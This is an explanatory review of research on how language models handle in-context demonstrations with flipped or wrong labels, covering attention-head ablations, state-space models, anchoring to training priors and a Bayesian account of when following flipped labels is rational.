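Halawi and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models were treating the flipped labels as new names for the classes and ignoring what "Positive" and "Negative" mean. If they were, the middle layers should look the same with meaningless labels. With the real words, accuracy in GPT-J's middle layers rose above chance, but when the researchers replaced them with "A" and "B", it never did. So after film reviews with flipped labels, the middle layers already lean towards the ordinary answer, and the later layers overwrite it.

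### The attention heads that copy labels

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP, a small neural network that works on each word separately. Each head selects which words to draw on in its own way. Halawi and colleagues removed the late attention heads, the late MLPs or both by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 14 datasets.

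| Model | Labels in prompt | Full model | Without late layers | Without late heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Flipped | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J | Flipped | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Flipped | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

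In GPT-J, removing the late heads raised accuracy after examples with flipped labels by 10 points and lowered it by only 1 point after correct ones. Removing the late MLPs changed very little, which suggests that the copying happens in the heads. In GPT-NeoX, none of the three removals changed accuracy after flipped labels by as much as a point, and the standard errors are about 1.5 points. The evidence for this mechanism therefore comes mostly from GPT-J.

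In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next word. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some heads do the same when the new item only belongs to the same class as an earlier one. Their toy task, called Unnatural, asks whether an object is a plant/vegetable, a sport or an animal. If the flipped demonstrations label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the question is "beet", what they call a false induction head attends to the word "sport" after the other vegetables and raises its probability.

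To find such heads they computed a prefix-matching score for every head:

PM = Σ Att(x, yᵢ) [same class as x] − 1 ÷ (L − 1) × Σ Att(x, yᵢ) [other classes]

Att(x, yᵢ) is the head's attention to the label of demonstration i when the model is about to answer question x, and L is the number of labels. The first sum covers the demonstrations whose input belongs to the same class as the question, and the second covers the rest. With three classes, a head that puts 60% of its attention on labels after vegetables and 10% on the labels of each other class scores 0.6 − 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.5 on "beet". A head that attends equally to each class scores 0, however much it attends to labels overall. For example, 30% on each class gives 0.3 − 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

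A high score shows only where a head attends. To test whether such heads cause the errors, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. The accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with flipped labels shrank by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets, while accuracy with correct labels fell by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads barely reduced the gap and sometimes widened it.

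They also applied the logit lens to the output of the five heads alone on the toy task. On average, the heads raised the score of the flipped label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

The average of 38.9% should be read with caution because it is an average of percentages, so a tiny gap counts as much as a large one. In the version of the test with random labels, removing the five heads cut the gap on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, by 116%, but removing random heads also cut it by 47%. Such large changes suggest there was hardly any gap to begin with. The gap can also shrink because accuracy after correct labels falls. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, the gap shrank by 29%, but accuracy after correct labels fell by 6 points. The results are more convincing for Financial Phrasebank,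 AG News and DBpedia (topics from Wikipedia), where the gap shrank by about a third and accuracy after correct labels rose by 2 points.

### From one toy task to fourteen datasets

Halawi and colleagues picked the five heads using only the toy task of vegetables, sports and animals, yet removing them also narrowed the gaps on film reviews, news and medical questions. If GPT-J had a separate mechanism for copying labels in each task, removing these heads should not have affected those gaps, so at least part of the mechanism must serve many tasks. This is the best argument in their work that imitation is general, and it doesn't depend on the size of the gap on any one dataset.

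Shared machinery makes it likely that a model can copy on a new task, but not that copying will determine its answer. The influence of copying also depends on how strongly the rest of the model favours the true answer. Halawi and colleagues tested removing the five heads only in GPT-J, where the late heads mattered most. In their abstract, they are suitably cautious and call the heads "a possible mechanistic cause" of overthinking.

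About 60% of the gap remained after the removal. Halawi and colleagues offer two explanations. They may have missed some of the responsible parts of the model, or setting a head's output to zero may lower accuracy for unrelated reasons. They suggest replacing the output with its average value instead. On the toy task, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than removing five, which fits the first explanation.

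Based on the accuracies in the table, removing every attention head after layer 16 of GPT-J reduces the average gap from 28 to 17 points, or by 40%. Removing only the five heads reduced it by about as much, so most of the remaining gap probably arises by layer 16. On nearly every dataset, half of the final gap was already present by layer 14.

Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text classification, with a large number of wrong demonstrations. They defend the set-up by arguing that people often make consistent mistakes, like a novice programmer who always uses the wrong name for a method. Their models were also small and openly available, with at most 20 billion parameters, whereas Wei and colleagues tested flipped labels on much larger proprietary models.

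### Copying a rule instead of a word

A false induction head copies a word that is already in the prompt. Copying can produce a wrong label, but many mistakes follow a rule that gives a different wrong answer each time. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested such a rule with additions whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. They kept the answer to the final question out of the demonstrations, so the models couldn't succeed by copying a number.

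All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the off-by-one rule, and more demonstrations always made them better at applying it. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 applied it almost perfectly after eight. In tests with single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer in 33% of cases after four demonstrations and 86% after 16.

Ye and colleagues traced the behaviour in Gemma-2 to a chain of attention heads. They propose that the model computes the ordinary sum by the time it reaches an equals sign. If the next number is one higher, a first group of heads records the discrepancy. At the final question, a second group retrieves it and adds one to the new sum, and a third group seems to combine the results. When the researchers replaced the output of six heads in the second group with what those heads produce after correct additions, off-by-one answers fell from 86% to 0%, and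 every answer became the ordinary sum. Replacing six random heads made little difference. As in GPT-J, the ordinary answer was still available inside the model, but in Gemma-2 a few heads accounted for nearly all of the effect.

The same heads also affected other tasks. In a flipped-label test on factual questions, Ye and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and shifted every answer in the demonstrations by one letter, from A to B or from B to C. The model followed the shift on a fair share of the questions. Replacing the six heads made it do so much less often and give the right letter more often. Some shifted answers remained, so other parts of the model must contribute. The heads also helped with ciphers and with addition in base 8, where following the demonstrations is correct, so their activity alone doesn't show whether the model is copying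 an error or doing the task properly.

Gemma-2 also had trouble learning base-8 addition. An ordinary sum needs correcting in base 8 only when a column adds up to 8 or more. After 32 demonstrations, the model left most of the sums that needed correcting unchanged, and made the right correction in only 16 of 100 cases of one kind and 14 of 100 of another. Many human errors, such as forgetting to carry a digit, also occur only under certain conditions, so a model of this size may copy them less readily than a fixed shift.

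### One wrong demonstration among several

In most of these experiments, all the demonstrations were wrong. Jiao and colleagues instead tested prompts in which a single demonstration contradicts all the others. They used two tasks that a model can do only by learning from the prompt. In Operator Induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and then ask for 6 ? 3. Three of the four demonstrations are additions, so the answer should be 9. In Fake Word Inference, invented words stand for colours and objects, and one demonstration gives the wrong colour for a word.

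They tested two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion. All four wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without demonstrations, the models identified the operator 32 to 42% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and almost never got the invented words right. With correct demonstrations, they usually scored above 80%, and Qwen3-4B scored 99 or 100% on both tasks.

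Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points on Operator Induction. The loss persisted in prompts with seven correct demonstrations and one wrong one. It also depended on the wrong demonstration's position in the prompt, although every demonstration was equally informative.

Most of the answers that went wrong matched the corrupted operator (81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B). A model that picked one of the two wrong operators at random would match the corrupted one at most half the time.

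Since the models had no prior about the hidden operator, their error was in how they weighed the evidence in the prompt. A learner that counted the demonstrations would always follow the majority.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for where the models went wrong. They trained probes to detect whether a given operator appeared in the demonstrations, and in the early and middle layers the probes found both the correct and the corrupted one. This result is not very informative, since both operators were in the prompt. The logit lens test, in which they changed the question to ask the model to name the operation, is more informative. With four correct demonstrations, the correct operator had a probability of 0.53 in the last layer shown for one of the models, and the wrong operator had a probability close to zero. With one of the four corrupted, the correct operator had 0.39 and the wrong one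 0.22, more than a third of their combined probability. Neither operator had much probability until the late layers.

From this, Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two stages, each with its own kind of attention head. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the demonstration there is wrong. The researchers find these heads by multiplying the amount of attention by the size of the change. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, are those whose support for the correct operator over the corrupted one drops most when the wrong demonstration appears.

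In relative terms, switching off five to ten of these heads raised accuracy by at most 11.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen3-0.6B, 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9% for Qwen3-4B. If a model's accuracy had dropped from 90% to 74%, a relative gain of 10% would restore about 7 of the 16 lost points, and a gain of 2% would restore one or two. Switching off random heads always lowered accuracy slightly.

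The late heads were again partly shared between tasks. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Switching off the susceptible heads found with invented words improved performance on Operator Induction by an average of 3.8% across the four models. This agrees with what Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J, though the effect is much smaller and was measured on only two artificial tasks.

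### Models that are not transformers

Every mechanism described so far depends on attention heads, which can use information from any earlier word in the prompt. State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads. They process the prompt in order and update a fixed-size summary of it at each word. Hybrid models combine the two designs. If imitation came from attention alone, state-space models should be less prone to it.

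*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compares three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The next table gives macro-F1 scores, in percent, for 16 classification datasets and prompts with 32 demonstrations. The researchers scored answers against the true labels in the three middle columns and against consistently flipped labels in the last two, where a higher score means that the model followed the flipped labels more often.

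| Model | True labels: no demonstrations | True labels: all correct | True labels: all wrong | Flipped labels: no demonstrations | Flipped labels: flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformer) | 33.8 | 49.3 | 29.0 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (transformer) | 27.7 | 38.8 | 23.9 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B (transformer) | 28.7 | 37.4 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 32.9 | 39.8 | 23.5 | 34.6 | 42.9 |
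| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 34.5 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Mamba-1.4B (state-space) | 34.6 | 36.6 | 23.8 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B (state-space) | 34.1 | 34.9 | 23.8 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

Every model was less accurate when all the labels were wrong than when all were correct. The drop was 11 to 13 points in the state-space models and 15 to 20 in the transformers, but the state-space models were also less accurate to begin with. Flipped demonstrations raised agreement with the flipped labels by 5 to 9 points in all seven models, including the state-space models, which have no attention heads, so a model can pick up a wrong rule without them.

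It's less clear that these models were overriding knowledge. With no demonstrations, six of the seven scored higher against the flipped labels than against the true ones, and the seventh scored about the same. They could barely do the tasks, so they had little knowledge to override. The researchers' conclusion that all the models can learn new associations from a prompt therefore seems safer than a claim that they give up right answers.

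The models did much better on a second group of 17 tasks that draw on stored facts or simple word changes, such as naming a country's capital. They scored between 61 and 73% after 32 correct demonstrations, and between 5 and 19% after 32 wrong ones. Mamba scored highest after wrong demonstrations and was the only model that still did better than it had with no demonstrations. The wrong answers in the prompts followed no consistent rule, so the drop in scores is not strictly copying. When 8 of the 32 answers were right, scores recovered to between 32 and 49%. A minority of consistent answers can evidently guide a model when the rest of the prompt is noise, much as a single wrong operator could mislead the models that Jiao and colleagues tested.

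Models with similar scores may use different mechanisms. The researchers measured what each head contributes when a model performs a task from correct demonstrations, then added those contributions when the prompt had no demonstrations. This improved performance on the factual tasks in the transformers, in Mamba and, through their attention layers, in the hybrids, but it did very little in Mamba2. The researchers did not look for induction heads, so their work does not show whether Mamba has a counterpart to the false induction heads in GPT-J. They also could not control the models' training data, which may explain some of the differences.

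Theory suggests a way Mamba could resist wrong demonstrations. In *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer Mamba and a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Both learn two-class tasks from prompts in which some demonstrations carry an outlier, an extra feature that makes their labels unreliable. In their example, every film review that mentions James Bond, even a scathing one, might be labelled positive.

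Li and colleagues prove that the simplified transformer can generalise well only if fewer than half of the demonstrations contain outliers. The Mamba model can tolerate a share of up to p × (training prompt length ÷ test prompt length), where p is the share of demonstrations with outliers in training. For example, if 60% of the demonstrations had outliers in training prompts of 20 demonstrations, the model tolerates up to 80% in test prompts of 15. It does so with a gate, a component that reduces the weight of demonstrations that contain the telltale feature or are far from the question.

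The result depends on that feature. The outliers in the test must resemble ones from training, so the model has in effect already learned which demonstrations to ignore. An ordinary film review with the wrong label has nothing in its text that marks it as mislabeled, and the pretrained Mamba models in the table above lost accuracy when the labels were wrong.

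## The view that models stay anchored to their training

Flipped labels pulled many, but not all, of GPT-J's answers towards the wrong rule. On a third view, demonstrations can't do much more than this. They can refine or partly shift the answers a model learned to give in training, but can't replace them. Krishna Kumar goes further than Kossen and colleagues and claims that a few-shot prompt cannot make models with 1 to 12 billion parameters use a label such as "positive" with the opposite meaning.

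### Slow to change or unable to change

A model that still leans on its training after 20 flipped demonstrations may be unable to give up its prior, or it may just need more evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a simple model that helps to separate the two. They treat a prompt as evidence for one hypothesis over another. Applied to flipped labels, the hypotheses are the flipped rule and the ordinary one, and Bayes' rule gives:

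log odds of the flipped rule = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the flipped rule applies, before the first demonstration. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the prompt's labels under the flipped rule divided by their probability under the ordinary rule.

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the flipped rule, and each flipped demonstration is three times as probable if that rule holds. Six demonstrations multiply the odds in its favor by only 729, so the flipped rule becomes the more probable one at the seventh. Language models seem to learn more slowly than this. In the fitted model of Bigelow and colleagues, the evidence from N demonstrations grows in proportion to N^(1−α) instead of N, so each new demonstration adds less than the one before. With α = 0.5 and the same prior, the flipped rule would not become the more probable one until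 the 40th demonstration.

On this account, enough examples can override any prior. As examples are added, the probability of the new behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, barely changing at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off near its maximum. A prompt with only enough examples to reach the flat early part of the curve will make the prior look permanent. To show that a prior is permanent, researchers have to find a curve that levels off below the level reached with correct labels.

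### Flipped labels in prompts filled to the limit

Kossen and colleagues looked for such a curve with the ten models and nine tasks of their random-label experiment. They again filled each prompt to its limit and averaged over 100 random sets of demonstrations. They swapped the labels in the seven two-class tasks and rotated them in the other two, so that world news was labelled "sports", sports news was labelled "business", and so on.

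They scored the answers against the flipped labels. The table gives the difference between a model's score after correct demonstrations and its score after flipped ones, first in log likelihood and then in points of accuracy. A difference near zero means the model learned the flipped rule about as well as the ordinary one. The accuracy figures are noisy, with standard errors of up to 8 points.

| Task | Demonstrations (Llama 2, Falcon) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
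|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 140, 67 | 0.41 / 34 | 0.08 / 2 | 0.48 / 49 | 0.33 / 15 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 79, 39 | −0.04 / −3 | 0.08 / 1 | 0.37 / 39 | 0.25 / 17 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 73, 37 | 0.36 / 15 | 0.35 / 13 | 0.58 / 34 | 0.74 / 36 |
| Hate speech | 76, 28 | 0.26 / 26 | 0.18 / 0 | 0.19 / 20 | 0.27 / 20 |
| News topics (AG News) | 45, 25 | 0.87 / 47 | 0.90 / 51 | 1.38 / 63 | 1.00 / 58 |
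| Medical question pairs | 47, 23 | 0.01 / 1 | 0.24 / 11 | 0.05 / 13 | 0.20 / 28 |
| MRPC | 40, 21 | −0.02 / −5 | 0.15 / 20 | 0.02 / 7 | 0.19 / 32 |
| RTE | 28, 15 | 0.22 / 32 | 0.21 / 7 | 0.05 / 10 | 0.39 / 25 |
| WNLI | 57, 30 | 0.00 / 1 | 0.08 / 5 | 0.12 / 12 | 0.09 / 16 |

Most of the differences are positive, so flipped rules were usually harder to learn. Some of the small differences in the bottom four rows mean little, because the smaller models could barely do those tasks even with correct labels.

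Kossen and colleagues base their argument mainly on the models' confidence. After flipped demonstrations, the predictions had higher entropy, meaning the models spread their probability more evenly over the possible labels. The curves also levelled off before the prompt was full, while a gap remained. They infer that more demonstrations would be unlikely to close the gap, and that training has a permanent effect.

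Llama 2 70B fits this description poorly on film reviews, sentence subjectivity and hate speech. Its accuracy in following flipped labels was within 2 points of its accuracy in following correct ones. Random labels had lowered its accuracy by about 30 points on each of these tasks, so it had learned the reversed rule rather than just being confused by the flipped prompts. On film reviews, the prior from training still had a small effect, but it rarely changed an answer. The log-likelihood difference was 0.08, which means that the demonstrated label got about 92% of the probability it would have had in a correctly labelled prompt.

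The results on news topics support the anchoring view much more strongly. The accuracy gap there was between 37 and 71 points in all ten models, and Llama 2 70B did no better than the rest. But because the articles are long, only 45 demonstrations fit in the prompt, or about 11 per topic, compared with about 70 per class for film reviews. Flipping two labels may also be easier to learn than rotating four, because "say the opposite" covers both labels, while each topic's new label has to be learned separately. Kossen and colleagues could not check whether longer prompts would have closed the gap, since Llama 2 accepts only 4,096 tokens and the other models 2,048.

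When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, even Llama 2 7B learned the flipped rule as well as it learned the ordinary one. Wei and colleagues generally found that small models ignored flipped labels, but on this dataset all their models lost accuracy, which they could not explain. Perhaps the training text only loosely ties the words "subjective" and "objective" to these sentences, so the prompt has little to override. The dataset can't be the whole explanation, because Falcon 7B had a gap of 39 points on it.

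### Labels without a prior

If the gap comes from training, it should disappear when training gives the model no reason to prefer one set of labels. Kossen and colleagues tested this by replacing "negative" and "positive" with A and B, and then with B and A. The models learned both versions about equally well. Learning was slower than with the ordinary labels but faster than with the flipped ones, which is the order the anchoring view predicts.

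They also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The model had to name the sender of each of 109 private messages between two of the researchers. All but one of the models did better than guessing, so they had learned something new from the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two names, the accuracy of the Llama 2 models stayed about the same. Reversed labels are therefore not harder to learn in themselves, but they become harder when training has already tied each label to a meaning.

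### Announcing the flip

Kossen and colleagues tested whether adding a sentence at the top of the prompt could do what the demonstrations alone could not. They tried three versions, telling the model in one that negative means positive and positive means negative, in another to ignore all prior knowledge, and in the third to flip the meaning of every answer.

The warnings helped most on film reviews with the older LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B, but even there only in short prompts. As demonstrations were added, performance sometimes dipped, and the warning seemed to lose its effect. In long prompts, performance levelled off below the ordinary level with or without a warning. Llama 2 70B barely responded to the warnings. Calibrating the predictions with the method of Zhao and colleagues didn't remove the gap either.

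Kossen and colleagues doubt that any wording would have worked with these models, but they suspect that a more capable model could flip all its zero-shot answers when told to. They did not test models trained on human feedback, which are meant to follow instructions, so the failure of the three sentences is weak evidence about those models.

### Demonstrations near the question

In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues changed the rule partway through the prompt. One version began with ordinary labels and then switched to flipped ones, another did the reverse, and a third alternated between the two. When a prompt contained as many flipped as ordinary demonstrations, a learner that weighed them all equally would give the same answers in all three versions.

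In almost every combination of model and task, the answers depended on the order of the demonstrations, and the models leaned towards whichever rule they had seen last. Their predictions began to shift as soon as the rule changed. For Llama 2 70B on hate speech, the different orders gave similar results at first, and a clear difference appeared only when the researchers moved the switch to the 30th demonstration.

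This differs from the recency effect that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, where the model favoured label words that appeared often near the end of the prompt. Here the same label words could appear throughout, but the rule connecting them to the inputs changed. A wrong demonstration should therefore do more damage just before the question than at the start of a long prompt.

Recency might also help explain why the flipped-label curves level off. If each demonstration counts for 10% less than the one that follows it, the weights (1, 0.9, 0.81, ...) never add up to more than 10, so a prompt of any length carries the evidence of at most ten demonstrations. A prior worth 12 demonstrations would then survive any prompt, although a learner that weighed all demonstrations equally would abandon it at the 13th. The plateau would still limit what a prompt can do, but it would come from how the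 model adds up evidence and wouldn't require an especially strong prior.

### Small models with up to eight demonstrations

The most sweeping version of the anchoring view comes from Krishna Kumar, who tested eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families on eight datasets. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight demonstrations, and results are averaged over five random selections. Outputs that named none of the labels did not count. The next table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight demonstrations in the few-shot prompts. The last two columns describe its answers after flipped demonstrations.

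| Dataset | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Gap (points) | Followed the flip | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 51.6 | 0 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 52.6 | 0 |
| AG News (topics) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 35.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 0 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 13.1 | 46.3 | 0 |
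| MNLI (inference) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 18.7 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| SNLI (inference) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 | 28.4 | 0 |

The gaps are largest on the datasets at the top of the table, where the model did best without demonstrations. The gap on film reviews is more than six times the gap on QQP, where zero-shot accuracy was lowest. If a strong prior protected a model from flipped labels, the gaps should be smallest where zero-shot accuracy was highest.

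Part of the reason is that accuracy can fall further when it starts higher. Zero-shot accuracy also reflects both how well the model can tell the classes apart and how firmly it connects each class to its label word. A model has to tell good reviews from bad ones before it can detect that the labels are reversed, so performing the task well may make the false rule easier to learn.

Zero-shot accuracy also doesn't predict the gap when the dataset stays the same. On QQP, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B scored 84.2% and 85.0% zero-shot, but their gaps were 9 and 19 points. The strength of a model's prior, at least as measured by zero-shot accuracy, doesn't explain the pattern.

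The prompts make the results harder to interpret. Each one opened with an instruction, such as to classify a review's sentiment as POS or NEG, and the flipped demonstrations contradicted it. A model that kept giving the true label may have done so because of the instruction as much as its training. Kossen and colleagues gave no instruction in their main experiment.

### A measure that can only be zero

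Krishna Kumar's main result is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the paper's formula always gives zero. The abstract describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, yet even a model that reversed every label perfectly would score zero.

By the abstract's definition, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the share of answers that followed the flipped labels, which ranged from 20.8% to 55.3%. The paper reports these figures as "prompt alignment", but it relies on the zeros to conclude that small models cannot override the meaning of a label.

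The evidence that correct demonstrations merely refine the prior is also weaker than it looks. On SST-2, the Llama model gave the same answer with and without correct demonstrations on 89.8% of the reviews. But most of that agreement follows from its accuracy, which was 90.4% without demonstrations and 92.5% with them. With only two possible answers, two sets of predictions that accurate must agree on at least 82.9% of the reviews. The QQP results look much more like the demonstrations replacing the prior than refining it. The model gave the same answer with and without them on only 34.9% of the question pairs. The demonstrations nearly doubled its accuracy, and only about a third of the correct answers it gave with them matched its zero-shot answers.

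### Partial copying and confusion

Even without the override rate, the results are useful, though they support different conclusions for different models. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label for only 37.4% of SST-2 reviews after eight flipped demonstrations, compared with 91.9% after correct ones. Guessing would have produced about 50%. The model must have followed the flipped labels on roughly 30% of the reviews if it guessed on the rest, or on 65% if it ignored the flip on the rest. A model of this size can evidently give up right answers to follow reversed labels, though not consistently.

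Gemma-3-4B comes closest to the anchored model that Krishna Kumar describes. It still scored 81.6% on SST-2 after eight demonstrations with flipped labels, 9 points below its score after correctly labeled ones, and it was almost as steady on IMDB.

When classifying news topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the demonstrated wrong topic 20.8% of the time, only about 3 points more often than an unrelated wrong topic and less than the 25% expected from guessing. Wrong answers on SNLI were similarly split almost evenly between the demonstrated label and the other wrong label, whereas on MNLI most errors matched the demonstrated label.

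Some of these matches may be ordinary mistakes, because Krishna Kumar used one fixed rotation per dataset. On AG News, the demonstrations disrupted the old rule without teaching the model the new one. The anchoring view doesn't predict this much confusion, since a model anchored to its training would have stayed near 85%.

Between four and eight demonstrations with flipped labels, accuracy on SST-2 fell in all eight models, by 3 to 29 points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 86.6% after one demonstration to 76.4% after two, 68.6% after four and 47.4% after eight. Accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped, so these results can't show what would have happened with more demonstrations.

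The even smaller models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* also came to agree with the flipped labels more often as the demonstrations accumulated.

### Training on the flipped examples

Researchers can teach a model a flipped rule by prompting or by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on the examples. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, using Gemma-2 27B and a puzzle called Navigate, in which the model reads a list of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the model had to answer No when they did and Yes when they did not.

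With demonstrations alone, the model struggled severely. It did much better after fine-tuning on examples of the same flipped task, and better still after fine-tuning on prompts that contained demonstrations. The examples must therefore have held enough information to teach the rule, but the model failed to extract it from the prompt. A sentence saying that all answers were flipped improved results much further, unlike the warnings that Kossen and colleagues tried, but in this study the model had also seen that sentence during fine-tuning.

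This model also gained little from long prompts when the labels were correct, so its trouble with the flipped puzzle may come partly from a general weakness at learning rules from prompts, and not only from its prior. Across 23 hard reasoning tasks, including Navigate, its average accuracy from demonstrations alone was 64.6% with 30 examples available and 64.2% with about 150. In a task that required tracking whether a running count was even or odd, it scored below 2% with 300 demonstrations, while fine-tuning on about 100 examples brought it to 100%.

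### Flipped labels in prompts with many demonstrations

Testing directly whether a prior is permanent or only strong requires longer prompts than Kossen and colleagues used, and a model that can make use of them. Bigelow and colleagues tried such prompts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Krishna Kumar also tested. In their main tasks, the model had to say whether it would make certain statements, and the demonstrations answered as a psychopath or a narcissist would. The model's training made such answers improbable at first. With up to 128 demonstrations, their probability rose along the predicted S-curve until it levelled off, so demonstrations can overturn at least some preferences learned in training.

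The same researchers also permuted the three sentiment labels on sentences from Financial Phrasebank, a test taken from Agarwal and colleagues' 2024 study of prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a new persona. Apparently, the meaning of an ordinary word like "positive" is harder to change than the model's account of what it would say.

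This result fits a strong prior better than a permanent one, though it comes from one dataset and one flipped rule. It also suggests that eight demonstrations are far too few to establish what a model of this size cannot learn. The 73 demonstrations that Kossen and colleagues could fit into a Llama 2 prompt for the same dataset may also have been too few.

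## When following wrong examples is an error and when it is the task

A model that gives up its old answers after many flipped demonstrations may have copied a mistake or learned the task the prompt sets. Halawi and colleagues call this false context-following and treat it as a harm, because the model picks up the user's errors along with the user's intentions. Wei and colleagues instead treat it as an ability to override what the model learned in training. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, the same reply could count as a failure or a success, depending on whether the researchers scored it against the true labels or the flipped ones.

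Following wrong examples can be either an error or the task, because prompts often don't include an explanation of the labels. Suppose a help desk marks messages as "positive" when they contain a complaint, so angry messages are positive and thank-you notes are negative. Someone who sees only the labelled messages can't tell this scheme from a sentiment dataset with its labels reversed by mistake.

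### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how quickly a careful reader should change their mind. Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.001 for the flipped task and 0.999 for ordinary sentiment classification, and 10% of labels are mistakes under either task. A flipped label is then 90% likely under the flipped task and 10% likely under the ordinary one, so each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds of the flipped task by 9.

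| Flipped demonstrations | Odds of the flipped task | Probability of the flipped task | Probability that the next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 729 to 999 | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 999 | 87% | 79% |
| 5 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% | 89% |

At the fourth demonstration, the flipped task becomes more likely than the ordinary one. A reader who has seen 40 flipped demonstrations and has no other information should give flipped answers. If a model does the same, its low score against the true labels is not a sign of bad reasoning.

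When 20 labels are correct and 20 are flipped, their effects cancel out, because each correct label divides the odds by 9 and each flipped label multiplies them by 9. The odds stay at 1 to 999, so the true label is still by far the most likely answer.

The reader might also suspect that the labels are random. One correct and one flipped label have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if labels are random, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under either task. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds of random labels by about 2.8. If random labels also start with a probability of 0.001, they become the most probable explanation after seven pairs. But random labels favour neither answer, so the reader's choice still depends on the other two explanations, and the ordinary task remains about 1,000 times as probable as the flipped one. The reader becomes less confident but gives the same answers, so log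 likelihood should get worse while accuracy stays the same.

GPT-J nevertheless lost 12 points of accuracy when half the labels were correct, which is hard to justify as sensible inference. Losses from random labels are easier to justify, because random labels rarely split evenly between correct and flipped. With 16 random labels and two classes, 23% of prompts have at least 10 flipped labels. Those prompts have at least four more flipped labels than correct ones, enough for the reader in the example to favour flipped answers.

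### Testing the assumptions

The exact prior makes little difference. If it were one in a million, the flipped task would become the more likely one at the seventh demonstration instead of the fourth. The error rate matters more. If 30% of labels were mistakes, each flipped demonstration would multiply the odds by only 2.3, and with the original prior the flipped task would become the more likely one at the ninth.

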